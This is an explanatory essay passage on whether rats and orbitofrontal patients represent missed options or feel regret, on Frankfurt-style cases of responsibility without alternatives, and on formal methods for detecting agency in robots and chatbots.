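Sometimes a rat skipped a good offer and then met a bad one. In one example, a rat that would normally wait 18 seconds for cherry skipped an 8-second wait, and then faced 25 seconds for banana. Steiner and Redish compared such episodes with two others that should cause only disappointment:

| Episode | First restaurant | Second restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible regret | Short wait, rat skips it | Long wait |
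| Comparison 1 | Short wait, rat takes it | Long wait |
| Comparison 2 | Long wait, rat skips it | Long wait |

After skipping a good offer, the rats more often paused and looked back towards the restaurant they had passed. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum resembled the activity seen when the rats entered that restaurant much more than the activity seen when they received its food, so they seem to have represented the missed choice more than the missed meal. They were also more likely to accept the long wait, though the difference from the second comparison fell just short of statistical significance. When they did wait, they spent about 15 seconds on the food instead of the usual 25.

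This is good evidence that the rats represented an option they had passed up. It is less certain that they recognised their own mistake, because neither comparison included cases where a rat missed a good offer through no fault of its own. Researchers could add such cases by sometimes closing a restaurant just after the tone announced a short wait. If the rats looked back just as often, they would be responding to the lost opportunity, whether or not they had caused the loss.

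Humans don't behave quite like the rats either. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people in a virtual version of the task were less likely to accept a poor offer after skipping a good one, and less likely to pause. The difference could come from the species or the task, but it weakens the case for treating the rats' behaviour as a signature of regret.

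Other studies support the simpler claim that rodents represent missed options. Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, found that when rats reached a site and got no food, their orbitofrontal activity switched to represent the site where they would have got some. *Mice learn to avoid regret* reports that mice also change their later habits to avoid such episodes.

Even if none of this is regret, the rats are goal-directed agents. When Steiner and Redish made one restaurant serve three times as much food, the two rats they tested were willing to wait longer there. But nobody holds a rat morally responsible for skipping the cherry restaurant, even if it looks back at it for a long time.

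### Patients who report no regret

Adults with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex can speak and can understand that they missed an opportunity, but they may not mind having missed it. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared five such patients with 18 healthy people. Participants chose between two wheels of fortune, on which they could win or lose 50 or 200 French francs. They saw the result of the wheel they chose, and in some rounds the result of the other wheel too, and then rated how they felt.

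Healthy participants who had won 50 francs were unhappy if they saw that the other wheel would have won 200. The patients' feelings didn't depend on the other wheel. They were happier when they won than when they lost, and the experimenter checked that they had registered both results, so they were neither indifferent to money nor confused. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes reported normal regret.

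The patients also chose differently. In a statistical model of the choices, expected value influenced both groups, but only the healthy participants also avoided potential regret. Suppose one wheel wins 200 francs with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses 50, while the other wins 50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 50. The second has the higher expected value, 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 francs against 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 50 = 0, but also the greater potential regret. Someone who picks it may lose 50 and see that the first would have won 200, a difference of 250. Someone who picks the first can at worst lose 50 and see that the second would have won 50, a difference of 100.

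Healthy participants earned an average of 297 francs in the rounds where they saw both wheels and 69 in the others. The patients earned no more when they saw both, and lost 110 overall. This seems to support Pearl's view that agents learn from regret, but Camille and colleagues had arranged the game so that the wheel with the higher expected value won less often, to make sure people had something to regret. The patients lost money partly because they followed odds that would normally be a good guide. A regret-matching program could also have used the results of the other wheel without feeling anything.

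The patients acted on goals and chose between options, and nothing in the experiment suggests they lacked control over their choices. A judge deciding whether one of them had signed a contract freely wouldn't ask whether she would later regret it. Camille and colleagues suggest that the patients fail to grasp that they are liable for their own decisions. If they also failed to grasp this about wrongs against other people, it would matter to Strawson, who thought people stop making moral demands of someone incapable of remorse. But the experiment tested only bets, and someone may be unmoved by a lost bet and still feel guilty about hurting a friend.

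### Responsible without an alternative

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they did even if they could not have done otherwise. If he is right, blame doesn't require the ability to do otherwise that "should have" seems to imply.

In the usual version of his example, a man named Black wants Jones to kill Smith, but would rather not get involved. Black is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide, and he has a device that can control Jones's brain. If he sees that Jones is about to decide to spare Smith, he will use the device to make Jones decide to kill him. Black never has to use it, because Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and does so. Jones couldn't have avoided killing Smith, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had played no part.

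List's reply that Luther could have recanted by abandoning his values doesn't work for Jones, because Black would have stopped Jones from acting on better values. The main reply, from Robert Kane, David Widerker and others, is about how Black knows what Jones will decide. Perhaps Jones blushes beforehand only if he is going to spare Smith. If not blushing guarantees that he will decide to kill Smith, something settled his decision before he made it, and incompatibilists will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, Jones could still have decided to spare Smith at the last moment. Either way, incompatibilists don't have to accept that Jones was both responsible and without an alternative.

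Alfred Mele and David Robb answered with a case in which nobody has to predict anything. A second process in the man's brain will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he makes it himself at that moment, which he does. Critics doubt that the two processes could run without interfering with each other. A compatibilist doesn't need such an elaborate case, because she can accept that the missing blush guaranteed Jones's decision and still hold him responsible.

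Widerker also pointed out that Frankfurt's conclusion conflicts with "ought implies can". If Jones is to blame for killing Smith, he should have spared him, and by that principle he could have. But Black made sure he couldn't. Bassford's weaker principle, "ought implies can or could have", doesn't help if Black was ready to intervene all along. So one must either excuse Jones or accept that "you should have spared him" can fairly blame him even though he never could have. A compromise is to blame him for deciding to kill without being forced to, which he could have avoided by making Black step in. But that would be an odd thing to reproach him for, since Smith would have died anyway.

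The inference from "should have" to "could have" is therefore less secure than it looked in the case of the student at the movies. It is still a good rule of thumb, because few people have someone like Black ready to intervene in their choices.

Robots might have such an override more often than people do. Suppose engineers install one that makes a robot shoot whenever it is about to pass, and the robot shoots out of selfishness before the override does anything. On Frankfurt's view, a teammate's "you should have passed" could be fair blame even though the robot was unable to pass. The override also interferes with List's first test of control, because the robot would have shot even without intending to. To find out whether the intention controlled the shot, the engineers would have to disconnect the override and run the play again.

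### Finding agents without listening to them

Several researchers have proposed ways to detect agency from what a system does or how it works. With these methods, the observer thinks about what might have happened, so the system doesn't have to.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare two ways of predicting a system. One treats it as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and the other as an agent that pursues a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. Suppose a silent robot always kicks left in the first half, when the goal is on the left. "It kicks left" and "it wants to score" predict these kicks equally well. After half-time the goal is on the right, and the robot kicks right five times in a row. If the agent description gave each of these kicks a probability of 0.8 and the device description gave each 0.5, the evidence favours the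 agent description by (0.8 / 0.5)<sup>5</sup>, or about 10.5 to 1. An observer who began undecided should be about 91% sure that the robot is an agent.

A chatbot that comments on the game would be harder to classify. An observer may predict its reproaches equally well by assuming that it wants the players to improve or that it writes what people usually write after a missed pass. The classification also depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how probable each seems at the start.

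Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, many trained programs would have learned something else in a different world but stop adapting once training ends, so they count as agents only together with their training process.

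Engineers could test the silent robot by swapping two of its commands, so that the one for kicking left made it kick right and vice versa. If it soon learned to use the swapped commands, it would be an agent by this definition. They could test a chatbot by treating its reproaches as actions. Suppose they arranged for players to pass less often whenever they read "you should have passed". A chatbot that was trying to get the players to pass would notice and say something else, while one that was completing a familiar pattern would keep saying it. For the test to be fair, the chatbot would need to see the players' later moves.

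Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, offers a way to judge afterwards whether a system caused harm intentionally. It measures how much the system could influence the outcome (its agency) and how far it used that influence to bring the outcome about (its intention quotient):

agency = P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>

intention quotient = (P − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>)

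P is the probability of the outcome given how the system makes decisions, and P<sub>max</sub> and P<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest probabilities that any way of deciding could have produced. Suppose a soccer robot injures an opponent in a collision. Depending on how the robot played, the collision could have been anywhere from 10% to 90% likely, and the way it did play made the collision 70% likely. Its agency was 0.8 and its intention quotient was 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. On a slippery field, where a collision was between 85% and 90% likely whatever the robot did, its agency would be only 0.05 and the quotient would be weak evidence of intention. The method therefore generates similar scenarios, such as the same run on a dry field, and checks whether the quotient stays high when the robot has more influence.

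A high quotient still doesn't prove that the robot wanted to injure anyone, since a robot that always sprints for the ball may also make collisions likely. It would help to ask, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, whether the robot would still have run that way if the injury would have happened anyway. With a chatbot, the observer would first need an outcome that the chatbot's words could influence and a model of how players react to those words. Such a model is much harder to build than a model of a run across a field.

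Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, warn against relying on behaviour, because the best poker player can lose with bad cards and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They look instead at how a system processes information. The simplest systems respond directly to each input, and others have a memory but follow a fixed rule. Kagan and colleagues argue that an agent must belong to a third class, in which the system's own responses change its rule:

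R<sub>t</sub> = T<sub>t</sub>[I<sub>t</sub>] + ε<sub>t</sub>

T<sub>t+1</sub> = G(T<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>)

At time t, the system applies its current rule T to the input I and produces the response R, with some random error ε. G determines how that response changes the rule for next time. This is only a necessary condition, and a very modest one, since a simulated electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity meets it.

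A silent robot would meet the condition if it changed its play after each attempt, but not if its tactics were fixed. Whether a chatbot meets it depends on how the observer describes the chatbot. Its underlying network usually stays fixed during a conversation, but its earlier replies affect its later ones. An observer could say that the conversation changes the chatbot's rule, or that it only adds to the chatbot's memory. The robot can also be described either way, because one can always count T as part of a system's memory and G as its fixed rule. Kagan and colleagues want agency to be an objective feature of a system, so they need a principled way to separate its rule from its memory.

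| Approach | Silent robot that learns to score | Chatbot that reproaches players |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Agent, if a goal predicts its play better than a rule does | Unclear, if a rule about typical replies predicts as well |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent, if it adapts to swapped commands | Agent, if it drops reproaches that backfire |
| Cano Córdoba | Can assess whether it intended a foul | Needs a model of what its words do to players |
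| Kagan and colleagues | Meets the necessary condition | Depends on what counts as its rule |

The silent robot does at least as well as the chatbot in every row. But these approaches test for goal-directed agency, and a robot could pass all of them without being free in an incompatibilist's sense or deserving blame.
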